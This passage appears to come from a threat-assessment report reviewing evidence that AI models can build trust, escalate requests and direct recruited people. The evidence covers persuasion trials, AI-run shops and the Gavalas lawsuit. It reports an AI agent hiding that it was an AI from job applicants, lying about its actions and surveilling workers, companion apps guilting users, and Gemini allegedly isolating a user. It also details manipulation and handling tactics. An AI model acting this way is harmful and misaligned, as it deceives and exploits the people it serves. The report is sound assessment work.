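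Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007), meaning a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if people trusted the two partners equally. The AI also scored higher on each component of trust, but not always by a clear margin.

| Measure | What people rated | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Being able to talk freely and confide | 0.004 |
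| Connection | Feeling connected, more positive and less lonely | 0.020 |
| Reliability | Expecting the partner to keep promises | 0.076 |
| Online trust | Trusting the partner in chat and sharing personal details | 0.085 |
| Overall trust | The average of the scales | 0.007 |

The AI's lead was clearest on the measures most closely related to attention. Participants described it as a good listener who was interested in everything they said. Its lead on reliability could be due to chance, though a study of 22 people could easily miss a real difference.

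The other main result is that 46% of participants (about 10 people) installed the app the AI suggested, compared with 18% (about 4) for the human partner. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no test of it. Because everyone dealt with both partners, the right test counts only the people who complied with one and refused the other. If all four who followed the human's request also followed the AI's, then six people complied only with the AI and none only with the human, which gives p = 0.03. If even one of those four refused the AI, p rises to at least 0.07, so the result is suggestive but not strong evidence.

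The requests also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the human partner recommended a puzzle app. Some participants may have had more use for the productivity app. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants could have seen installing an app as one more research task. That can't explain the gap between the partners, but it makes installing the app a weaker sign of personal trust.

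The 10 people who withdrew cited lack of time or interest. Counting all of them as refusals would lower the rates to about 31% for the AI and 13% for the human partner. A bigger problem is that everyone who stayed had agreed to chat every day. A real manipulator has no such agreement, and many targets stop replying early on. The experiment therefore tests whether an AI can deepen a conversation that someone has already agreed to have, which is a poor model of a scam but a fairly good one of an office assistant.

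Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their human partners were not real scammers. The partners had six hours of training and took part during their normal working day, whereas scammers may have months of practice, so a professional might well have beaten the AI. This matters for whether criminals would gain by replacing their staff, but much less for an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model can't win someone's trust. That claim can be false even if a professional would do better than the model.

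The AI may also have won partly by being available. Participants sent it between 70% and 80% of all their messages, so the two relationships differed in the amount of contact as well as in quality. An experiment meant to isolate conversational skill would have had to equalise the amount of contact. For the assessor, though, constant availability is one of the model's real advantages, and a workplace assistant has it too.

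When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly guessed which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, and some participants had suspected the AI during the week but then decided it was human. Perhaps others had noticed something odd and not minded. Either way, the clues did not stop people from trusting it. The AI forgot one participant's name and mistakenly introduced itself a second time, and people readily accepted its excuses. A consistent identity may matter less than expected, at least for a week.

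Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled the conversation, with support from GPT-4o. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current models are far more capable.

### When people know it is an AI

Results from an AI posing as a human may not apply to an AI office assistant. In two experiments by Kleinert's team, 492 students in Germany spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to a series of questions with a partner. The partner's answers had all been written beforehand, either by six real students or by PaLM 2, an older Google model, playing six invented ones. The team varied both who had written the answers and who participants thought had written them. Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt to the partner by picking one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles.

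In the first experiment, all 322 participants thought their partner was human. When the questions were personal, they felt closer to the AI (4.48 on the nine-point scale) than to the real students (3.85). In small talk they felt closer to the students (4.33 to 3.82), but that difference could be chance (p = 0.091). The AI's personal answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt somewhat closer to partners whose answers had more of them (r = 0.24). The AI had to invent its memories, and these apparently worked as well as real ones, if not better. However, the experiment used only 12 sets of answers to personal questions, so six unusually reserved students could account for part of the gap.

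Kleinert and colleagues' second experiment, with 334 people, reused the personal-question groups from the first and added groups who were told that their partner was an AI. That label lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, whether a human or an AI had written the answers. People also wrote about 8% less to partners labelled as AI, but their closeness to those partners still rose by about one point during the conversation. The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". This is a stronger claim than the data support, because the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage found no clear effect (p = 0.155).

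The partner in this experiment never responded to anything the participant wrote, so it didn't show the attention that Gressel's participants praised most. A responsive AI might therefore offset some of the disadvantage of being labeled an AI. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that people felt 0.76 points closer to the warmest version of an AI than to the least warm. The equivalent difference was 0.41 points for competence and about a quarter of a point for either understanding feelings or sharing them. People felt slightly closer to a moderately competent version than to the most competent one.

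Some people trust an AI deeply while knowing that it is one. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) is based on interviews with people who have AI partners, one of whom trusted theirs more than their best friend. Participants said that human partners might gossip or pass on screenshots, so they saw the fact that the AI wasn't human as a reason to confide in it. Several had discussed with their AI whether to take part in the research, and two said they joined because the AI encouraged them. People who choose an AI partner are unlikely to be typical employees, but a developer still can't claim that nobody would take personal advice from a system they know is a machine.

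### Trials lasting several weeks

The best evidence on keeping rapport comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned a representative sample of 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm and sociable. Participants talked with their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study.

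On scales from 0 to 100, the friendlier versions made people feel 10.3 points more understood and 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended. They raised reliance and comfort with disclosing personal information by less than three points each. Comfort with disclosure was already high for every version, averaging 68. A moderately friendly version, which is closer to how commercial models already behave, was more effective than the most intensely friendly one.

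Over the month, people's liking for the AI fell while their attachment to it grew. The friendlier versions began with an 11-point lead in how engaging people found them, but this had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. People also felt less understood each week. Yet they felt sadder when conversations ended, mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as in a separate group who had talked with it only once, though Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two groups. On average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to a friendly version than to a cold one.

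A developer could fairly cite this as evidence that an AI's charm wears off, but an office assistant doesn't depend on charm. Ratings of helpfulness stayed level over the month and were no higher for the friendly versions, and people gradually warmed to the cold ones. An employee who keeps returning to the assistant because it is useful gives it regular contact without it having to befriend them first.

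Kirk's team also assigned some people to discuss personal and emotional matters with the AI and others to discuss British politics. The first group relied on the AI more, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. The gap in comfort with disclosure grew from 4.2 to 9.3 points. This is some of the clearest evidence that the effects of repeated conversations with an AI build up. A lasting relationship presumably requires memory and coherence over weeks, but in this trial access to earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes.

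Other trials suggest that people don't automatically become attached to an AI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial that assigned people to three weeks of either Replika or word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. The same paper summarises an audit of six companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, when users tried to say goodbye. These tactics significantly increased engagement, but prolonging a chat is a much smaller achievement than keeping someone's trust.

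*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people. Those who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less in contact with other people. People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to become more dependent on it. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not how much people used it, so the heavy users may have been lonelier to begin with.

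An AI could also gain influence by making other people seem less rewarding to talk to. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that flattering AI had this kind of effect, and that it was not concentrated among people with weak social ties or high prior trust in AI. If that holds up, an assessor can't assume that only lonely employees are at risk. An employee who finds colleagues tiring to talk to may also be less likely to tell them about an odd request.

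On the evidence scale, rapport is rated as shown in controlled trials with people. The trials covered up to a week with a disguised AI and up to four weeks when participants knew they were talking to an AI. None covered three months, and the AIs in the longer trials were not pursuing a hidden goal.

A manipulator also has to keep rapport after starting to ask for things. *Making Sense of Scams* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2026) examined 47 real scam conversations over the 40 exchanges before the first request involving money. The similarity between the two sides' vocabulary and grammar stayed about the same, but their messages grew further apart in meaning over the last ten exchanges. In one example, the scammer wrote at length about retirement paperwork and the victim replied that it all sounded very positive. This divergence may only mean that the scammer had changed the subject, and the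 study did not check whether honest conversations show it too. Still, it suggests that a researcher who judged rapport from friendly wording alone could miss a relationship that was already changing.

### Trust strong enough for betrayal

Risking prison for someone takes far more trust than installing an app or enjoying a daily chat. People who have run spies disagree about whether AI could build that much trust.

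The best-known sceptic is Sir Richard Moore, the former head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. In *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, head of SIS, 19 July 2023*, which SCSP quotes, Moore (2023) accepted that digital tools might come to predict human behaviour better than humans can. But he said that people's ability to confide in each other rests on "a sense of common humanity and purpose", and that some relationships would stay "uniquely, stubbornly human". He seems not to have changed his mind since leaving the job. Vanderbilt University's *Sir Richard Moore on alliances* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he still described MI6 as built on relationships of trust.

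Moore was speaking partly as a recruiter. In the same speech he invited Russians appalled by the war in Ukraine to work with MI6, so he had reason to emphasize human relationships. His claim also depends on what it means for one person to "genuinely" confide in another. If a genuine bond requires two humans, an AI can't form one by definition. But a manipulator only needs the other person to feel a bond, and one of Gressel's participants wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

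A better argument comes from a different part of the speech, where Moore described a woman who had penetrated German intelligence in Lisbon for MI6 in 1944. Generations of officers helped look after her in retirement, and she died just after turning 100. A source who risks everything needs to believe that somebody will keep promises for decades, and a model acting alone has no record of doing so. But an intelligence service could make the same promises through a model, and an employee who doesn't realise how serious a request is won't ask for lifelong protection.

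SCSP bases its doubts on qualities it considers uniquely human, such as empathy and intuition. The closeness experiments count against this argument if what matters is whether people feel understood, but they don't show that feeling understood is enough to make someone betray an employer.

Mulligan thinks persuasion is a core skill for case officers, who need it to get a meeting, recruit a source and keep the source working. He doesn't think it is unique to humans, because AI already rivals people at it "in specific, bounded settings". That qualification matters because the studies behind this claim measure persuasion in short, defined tasks. His main proposal is for AI to advise officers on how to talk to a source, which leaves the relationship with a human.

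Mulligan also suggests why AI persuasion might undermine itself. A message may be compelling because it is true or because its author is good at persuading, and the listener can't tell how much each contributes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and would hear a convincing case for it 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Hearing such a case should raise their confidence to 75%. If AI increases the 30% to 80%, the same case should raise their confidence only to about 53%. Mulligan concludes that as persuasion tailored to the individual spreads, it may be rational to put less trust in anything not said in person.

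This argument is about what people should do, and they may not do it. The participants in Gressel's experiment trusted a stranger they knew only through text messages. The argument is also weaker for in-person speech than Mulligan suggests because, as he notes, a case officer could already receive AI advice through a hidden earpiece during a meeting. Meeting face to face establishes who is speaking, which protects against faked voices and video, but the speaker's words could still be tailored to persuade. With an office assistant, by contrast, employees already know which system they are using and can judge it by months of answers, most of them presumably accurate.

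To decide between these views, researchers would need an experiment in which participants stand to lose something by acting on their trust in a new partner. Each participant would have a prior loyalty, such as a promise to protect another participant's information, and would lose real money by breaking it. They would talk for months with either an AI or a well-trained human, and only some would know which. Some of those with a human partner would also meet that partner in person.

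Moore's view predicts that the AI would keep up with the human on small favours and fall behind as the favours grew larger. If it fell behind only when people knew it was an AI, the obstacle would be the label, so a developer would be relying on the model always being identified as an AI and would need a control argument. Mulligan's argument instead predicts that human partners who only send text would also lose trust, and would lose more each time researchers repeated the experiment as AI persuasion became more common.

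A single well-documented case could settle part of the dispute sooner. If court records showed that someone knowingly gave secrets to an AI persona, and that no human ever took over the relationship, they would disprove the claim that only a human can build such trust. The lack of a known case is much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

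## Moving from small requests to large ones

An employee can trust an assistant completely and still refuse to hand over a confidential file. Recruiters and groomers seldom start with a request that large. The fake consultancies, for example, first paid applicants for an ordinary report. Incremental commitment is the skill of working up to a large request through small ones, and it works only if agreeing to the small requests makes the large one easier to accept.

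### The foot-in-the-door experiments

Freedman and Fraser (1966) ran the classic test on residents of Palo Alto, California, and described it in *Compliance without pressure*. In their first experiment, the large request was to let five or six men into the home for two hours to list household products. Of the women who heard only this request, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier. Of the women who had agreed to answer the questions but never had to, 33% agreed to the large request.

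In the second experiment, the researchers asked people to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawn. Only 17% agreed when this was the first request, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a small sign on the same subject two weeks earlier. An earlier small request involving a different cause or task raised agreement to about 48%, even though someone else made the second request.

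The famous 76% is far from typical. Psychologists often compare such results using Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For the lawn-sign result, g is about 1.5. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) pooled 37 comparisons in which both requests were for help with a good cause, and found an average g of 0.44. An effect of that size would have raised agreement to the lawn sign from 17% to about 31%. An older meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of only 0.17 even under the best conditions, which would have raised agreement to about 27%.

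Even these averages may be too high, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Ferguson and colleagues obtained unpublished results on related questions but none on this technique, and they advise treating their estimates as upper limits.

The effect also disappears under some conditions. According to *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, it occurs only when the request helps others, and it depends on whether the first request comes with an incentive but not on the delay between requests. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication of the original study in two countries. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and by 2013 it had no significant effect in either.

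### Why a first yes might matter

Researchers have proposed several reasons why agreeing to a small request could lead someone to agree to a larger one. According to self-perception theory, people work out what they are like partly by observing what they do, so someone who helps once may start to see themselves as helpful. A simpler explanation is that people want to be consistent, which is one of Cialdini's principles. People may also be reluctant to waste the effort they have already put in, which economists call the sunk-cost effect. Each request may also change their sense of what is normal, so the next one seems less strange.

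The evidence doesn't clearly favour self-perception theory. If the theory were right, a first act should have more influence when people perform it than when they only imagine it, and when the second act is of the same kind. Ferguson and colleagues saw signs of both patterns, but neither held up after they controlled for other differences between the studies. Dolinski (2009) reports a result that he considers a serious challenge to the theory. In *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, Gamian-Wilk defends the theory, arguing that the first request works by changing a person's self-image.

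In his review, *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, Burger (1999) finds support for six processes rather than one, including self-perception, consistency, commitment and reactance, which is resistance to feeling pushed. If several processes operate at once and some work against the request, that would help explain why the results vary so much.

Low-balling, a related technique, also supports the commitment explanation. Someone agrees to a request and then learns that it is slightly more demanding than they were told. Burger and Caputo (2015) pooled the published studies and found that the technique reliably increases agreement, especially when people have agreed publicly and the added demand is small. They suggest that people feel committed both to the action and to the person who asked. Commitment to the requester could matter more with an assistant that someone has used for months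 than with a stranger at the door.

The evidence favours some form of commitment or consistency but doesn't show which. Experiments with two requests reveal little about sunk costs or changing norms, because answering questions about soap is a small investment and a single step gives a person's standards little time to shift. Either process could matter more over three months than over three days.

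A larger problem for the case of the employee with the files is that the requests in all these studies were for something good or at least harmless. Ferguson and colleagues also pooled 18 comparisons in which people who had already behaved badly got a chance to do so again. The average effect was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.28 to 0.24, so one bad act did not reliably lead to another. People who had behaved badly were somewhat more likely to do a good deed afterwards. In other experiments, a good deed made a later bad one slightly more likely (g = 0.25), as if people had earned some leeway. An employee who has been generous with help might therefore become a little easier to corrupt. But the bad acts were things like cheating on a task, and nobody was patiently encouraging the participants to do worse.

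### When a language model asks

Three sets of experiments have measured what people do after talking with a model. Hackenburg and colleagues tested petitions and donations with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part twice. In a separate fundraising experiment, they compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, Save the Children, for seven years. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro. The figures below from their work compare people who talked to the model when it was told to use manipulative tactics with people who read information cards.

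| Experiment | People in the experiment | Comparison group | Action | Effect of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, first petition experiment | 8,000 | Neutral chat | Signing a real petition | +12.8 points |
| The same | 8,000 | Neutral chat | Donating from a bonus of up to £4 | +4.9% of the bonus |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, second petition experiment | 9,950 | Neutral chat | Signing a real petition | +19.7 points |
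| Hackenburg and colleagues, fundraising | 2,888 | Neutral chat | Donating from a £1 bonus | +21.3% of the bonus |
| Akbulut and colleagues, public policy | 3,603 | Information cards | Agreeing to sign a petition | About +7 points |
| The same | 3,603 | Information cards | Donating from a bonus | About +3 points, possibly chance |
| Akbulut and colleagues, finance | 3,309 | Information cards | Investing a bonus | About +10 points |
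| Akbulut and colleagues, health | 3,189 | Information cards | Giving up a bonus for a trial supplement | About +1 point, possibly chance |

Differences between the comparison groups explain some of the variation. A neutral chat gives people no reason to sign anything, but Akbulut's cards already contained arguments for one side, so Akbulut's figures show only what a conversation adds to those arguments. Hackenburg's petitions required a name and email address, which is a far milder disclosure than revealing an employer's secrets.

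In the fundraising experiment, the canvassers raised donations by only 6.6% of the bonus. The model did better partly because it persuaded more people to give, but mostly because donors gave more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new chance to donate, and neither the model nor the canvassers had any detectable effect. This is only weak evidence against the idea that one small gift commits people to a cause, because the share of people who had donated was only six percentage points higher with the model than with the canvassers, and nobody had kept in touch with the participants.

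### Persuading people and getting them to act

On average, the models changed both opinions and actions, but the two effects barely correlated in the first petition experiment. In the second, which compared eight strategies, the correlation was 0.18. With so few strategies, that estimate is very imprecise (95% interval about −0.6 to 0.8), so these results do not show that opinions and actions are unrelated.

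There is better evidence that opinions and signing respond to different things. In the first experiment, people's reports of how much they had learned closely tracked the change in their opinions (r = 0.87) but not whether they signed (r = −0.15). The models also changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did.

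Akbulut's results show a similar gap. In finance, 65% of people who initially preferred the other fund switched after talking with the model, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. That 30-point difference is three times the effect on investing. In health, 55% switched supplements, compared with 46% of the card readers, but the model had no clear effect on whether people gave up money or asked to see an adviser.

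A manipulator with a reluctant target would first need to change the person's mind and then get them to act. Models have done each separately, but none of these experiments had a model win over an opponent in one conversation and ask that person to act in a later one.

The closest test of incremental commitment is one of the eight petition strategies, in which the model asked people for increasingly specific verbal commitments. This raised signing by 20.6 points, compared with 16.2 for giving facts about the issue and 21.2 for helping people plan when and how to act. Gradual commitment worked about as well as most of the other strategies, so the result doesn't show that the gradual steps themselves helped. The test is also limited because the steps were only verbal and took place within a conversation of a few minutes.

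Akbulut's participants faced a series of increasingly demanding requests. However, the card readers faced the same series, so the design can't show whether agreeing to the earlier requests made people more likely to agree to the later ones. The missing experiment would have a model make a large request to two groups, only one of which had already agreed to smaller ones.

On the evidence scale, controlled trials have shown that a model can get people to take a small action, but incremental commitment, where small requests lead to larger ones, has been shown only in part or by proxy.

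### Knowing when to advance

Escalating also takes stage judgement. The best evidence that models have it comes from another petition strategy, in which the model could use any or all of the other seven and choose between them as the conversation went on. This strategy raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, but that was only 2.5 points more than the best single strategy.

This version's lead may not come from judgement. Participants later rated how strongly they had felt each strategy's intended effect, and this version scored high on nearly all of them. A model might produce those averages by choosing different techniques for different people or by using every technique on everyone. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could compare a model that decides when to change approach with one that follows the decisions made for another participant. If judging the individual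 matters, the first model should do better.

In Akbulut's health experiment, the model apparently failed to change course. Participants strongly agreed that it kept repeating the same points (4.25 out of 5 on average for the version that had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate). Among people who already leaned towards the supplement it was promoting or had no preference, 50% became much more convinced, compared with 58% of those who read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model stick closely to its instructions on health. If so, the result is poor evidence of what the model could do without those restrictions.

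The analysis of tactics is also ambiguous. In the public policy conversations, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and actions. The appeals may have put people off. But the same pattern would appear if the model turned to fear or guilt only after meeting resistance, and in that case it would have detected the resistance, even if it responded badly.

None of these experiments could test whether a model can detect when a target has disengaged. The participants were paid to stay, and no more than 4% dropped out of either petition experiment after the researchers assigned them to a conversation. When a real target stops replying, the manipulator must decide whether to wait, try again or give up. That decision may take days, whereas these conversations lasted minutes.

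Simulated people would make longer tests affordable. Akbulut's group generated conversations in which a language model played the participant and was instructed to have high or low expertise and high or low resistance. When told to manipulate, the model under test used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its responses to simulated participants, compared with 30.3% for real ones. The researchers think the simulated and real participants probably behaved differently. A model that adjusts correctly to a simulated person's hesitation may only have recognised how language models write when told to hesitate.

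Stage judgement therefore also rates as shown only in part or by proxy, and the evidence for it is thinner than for incremental commitment. The results from real people come from single conversations, and those from simulated people can't make up for that.

### Harmless requests as a stand-in

Researchers can't close the main gap in this evidence by running a more realistic trial, because a study that succeeded in leading employees step by step towards a crime would harm them. Akbulut's group invented even the charities, funds and supplements in its experiments. Every result is therefore a proxy for the behaviour in the claim, and could lead an assessor to overestimate or underestimate an AI's ability.

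Tests that use harmless requests probably overstate what a model could do. Signing a petition involves almost no effort or risk and fits most people's idea of themselves, while leaking files could get them fired and does not fit that idea at all. The meta-analyses support this concern, because the foot-in-the-door effect appears for good causes and Ferguson's group found no equivalent for bad behaviour. Low-balling works best when the added burden is small, which suggests a manipulator would need many steps to reach a serious request. Even if 90% of people agreed to each of ten steps, only 35% would complete them all.

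But the experiments also leave out most of the advantages a manipulator would have. The models had one short conversation with a stranger, and no second chance if the person refused. They could not wait until the person had a bad week at work, or offer anything the person badly wanted. A participant who had signed a petition had nothing to hide, whereas an employee who has passed on one minor document may already fear discovery and feel unable to report the next request. The experiments could therefore greatly understate the models' ability.

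These errors don't cancel out, because the first is about how much harder people are to move when the stakes are high, and the second is about how much harder a manipulator can try. High stakes don't make escalation impossible for human recruiters. Some recruits in Russia's sabotage campaign went from small paid tasks to major arson for people they had met only online. High stakes are therefore a reason to think the model is unlikely to succeed, but they don't show that it couldn't.

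Failure at harmless requests would have been more informative for an inability argument than success. If models could not even get people to sign petitions, a developer could reasonably doubt that they could obtain confidential files. Because models can get those signatures, the developer needs evidence that their influence declines as agreeing requires greater sacrifice. The most that anyone could give away in these experiments was a £4 bonus. Researchers could measure the decline ethically by increasing the sacrifice while keeping the requested act harmless.

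## Directing a person after they agree

An employee who leaks one file may refuse to leak another, or may confess to a colleague the next day. Handling, which means directing someone after they agree, can last for years. Even Aldrich Ames, who volunteered and didn't need to be recruited, needed handling, so it should be rated separately from recruitment. Its parts also differ enough that a model could be good at one and very bad at another.

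### What handling involves

Burkett touches on seven parts of the work, most of them briefly:

- setting tasks that suit the source's access;
- debriefing the source at meetings, which takes far less of the officer's time than preparing for them and writing them up;
- keeping the relationship secret, partly by teaching the source to be careful;
- answering fear and doubt, for example by talking about others who made the same choice;
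- sustaining motivation, for which Burkett thinks a source's self-confidence matters more than excitement, which soon fades;
- checking honesty, including whether the source will admit to not knowing something;
- ending the relationship or handing it over to another officer.

The hard part starts after the source agrees, because the officer now wants the source to be both more productive and more cautious. These aims conflict because every extra document is another chance to get caught. Sources grow careless when they are tired, and fear may lead them to stop or confess. A source who has no secrets left but still wants the money may make some up. The officer often learns of such problems only from the source, who has reasons to hide them. Burkett gives no figures for how often any of this happens.

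Even a source's dedication can be a problem. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and MI6 in the early 1960s, kept spying after it was clear that the Soviet authorities were closing in on him. Burkett's explanation is that people who have sacrificed a lot for a belief will go to great lengths to hold on to it. If so, an officer who has built up that commitment may also have to overcome it when the source should stop.

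The maintenance stage of grooming has a similar purpose, because the offender wants the abuse to continue and the child to stay silent. But the child has not agreed to anything and has no skilled job to do, so research on it is relevant mainly to secrecy and isolation.

### AI agents that employ people

The best evidence that an AI can direct people comes from open, paid work. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of a San Francisco shop in spring 2026. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. A similar agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm.

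Hiring went fairly well. Fortune (2026) reports that the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, screened résumés, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers, all without human help. Luna hired two full-time workers for the shop.

Managing the staff went less smoothly. Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the shop's second day, according to Moneywise. At the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that the baristas started a "Hall of Shame" shelf for Mona's odder purchases. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that in August both businesses were still struggling to make a profit.

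News emerged that month that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee for repeated lateness. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) reports that another worker called it the easiest job he had ever had. So an AI agent can hire people, give them work and dismiss them, and they will tolerate many mistakes from it. But Andon Labs legally employs Luna's workers and guarantees their pay, which gives them a reason to turn up whatever they think of Luna.

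The café also shows how a handler could lose authority. Burkett thinks a case officer's strongest claim to authority is knowing more about the operation than the source can. The baristas knew more about running a café than Mona did, but they could laugh at Mona's mistakes and carry on. A source who caught a handler in a comparable mistake might conclude that following instructions was dangerous.

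Luna chose not to tell applicants that it was an AI when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring someone, according to a summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), adds that Luna lied about what it had done in the shop and surveilled employees. An agent that hides something during hiring has shown that it will conceal facts from people it directs, but not that it can keep a secret from them for months or get them to keep one.

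RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people, provides evidence on a larger scale. Its early records suggest that posting a job is much easier than getting it done. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an agent that hires a person gains everything that person can physically do, such as driving a car or attending a meeting, though this may be true only in principle.

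Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 jobs on the site, 99 of which came through channels meant for software. A person can use those channels too, so the researchers don't treat all 99 as the work of autonomous AI. The jobs offered a median of $25 per worker and drew 50,953 applications. The people or agents who posted them had marked only 37 as completed, and 35 of those had no record of a worker filling a place. One of the researchers applied for a small job and did it, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

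The paper also says that 97.4% of the jobs were at least partly filled, which contradicts its own counts. The figure seems to come from counting 295 filled places as 295 jobs. Those 295 places are about 2.4% of the 12,049 on offer. The data come from the site's first weeks, so completion may have improved since, but they are poor evidence that AI agents can already direct large numbers of people.

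### Why secret work is harder

A barista who gets a strange instruction can ask a colleague about it, refuse it or complain to Andon Labs, but someone leaking files can do none of this safely. The leaker also has no contract to enforce if they aren't paid, and following bad advice once could end their career.

Mistakes therefore matter much more in secret work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a handler gives two instructions a week for 12 weeks and that 5% of them contain a serious error. In a café, that means one or two bad orders, which the staff can correct. If any such error would expose the source, the chance that all 24 instructions are safe is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. With a 1% error rate, it would be about 79%.

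A developer could cite the eggs and the empty shop as evidence that current AI agents are too unreliable to direct a recruited person. This argument has some force, but its strength depends on how many instructions the harm requires. It could also soon be outdated, because a newer model may make fewer errors.

Work can have a harmful purpose without seeming secret to the person doing it. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers on RentAHuman see the task but not what it is for. The site also labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 jobs, including all 99 that came through software channels. A worker who sees nothing wrong with a job doesn't need to be calmed or to keep a secret, so most of the handling is unnecessary. This leaves a gap in any inability argument that covers harmful errands in general. The gap matters less for the employee with the confidential files, who presumably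 knows they are confidential.

### The lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas's death

The most serious allegation that a chatbot directed someone is in a wrongful death suit that Joel Gavalas filed against Google in federal court in San Jose, California, on 4 March 2026. His son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida, had died by suicide in October 2025. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Jonathan was going through a divorce and had turned to Google's chatbot Gemini for comfort and to talk about video games. According to the suit, he came to believe that Gemini was conscious, captive and his wife.

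The complaint alleges that Gemini also isolated him, convincing him that he was under federal investigation and that his father was a "foreign intelligence asset", according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt*. It also alleges that Gemini sent him on violent missions, and that he travelled to a place near Miami's airport for one of them but found nothing there. The account covers about two months, but Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) quotes the suit's description of a "four-day descent" at the end, which included the missions.

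These claims are unproven. Google expressed sympathy for the family and said that Gemini is designed not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm. It also said that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline, and acknowledged that its models are not perfect.

Google has since asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) reports that Google argued in July that the family can't base such a claim on words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose AI model, and that the First Amendment protects the use of tools like Gemini. No court appears to have ruled on the motion. Even a ruling might not help an assessor much, because at this stage a judge normally assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law allows the claim.

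### Mirroring a user and pursuing a goal

Dexter Ingram, a former head of the US State Department's Office of Countering Violent Extremism, thinks the events alleged in the Gavalas case resemble the recruitment of a spy. He describes Gemini as finding a need, meeting it, then giving a small task followed by larger ones. He stresses that these are only allegations and that nobody at Google set out to build a case officer. He thinks the pattern emerged when a system trained to be engaging came into contact with a man in the worst year of his life.

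If Ingram is right about the cause, his comparison with handling is misleading, because a handler has a goal and keeps adjusting to reach it. A system can escalate just by mirroring a vulnerable user. It accepts what the person says, adds a little and repeats it in more confident terms, and the person's next message builds on that. The conversation can become extreme without the system aiming at anything.

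One way to tell a system that mirrors its user from one with a goal is to imagine the same system talking with other people. A mirroring system would produce a different story for each user, while a system with a goal would lead them all to the same result by different routes. Complete chat logs could also help by showing whether the user or the system introduced each new idea, and whether the system steered back towards a particular result when the user lost interest.

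*A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide* (Jones, 2026) reports that the suit accuses Google of designing the chatbot to "maximize engagement through emotional dependency". The suit doesn't claim that Gemini had a plan for Jonathan. Prolonging conversations is a kind of goal, but a trip to an airport doesn't particularly serve it.

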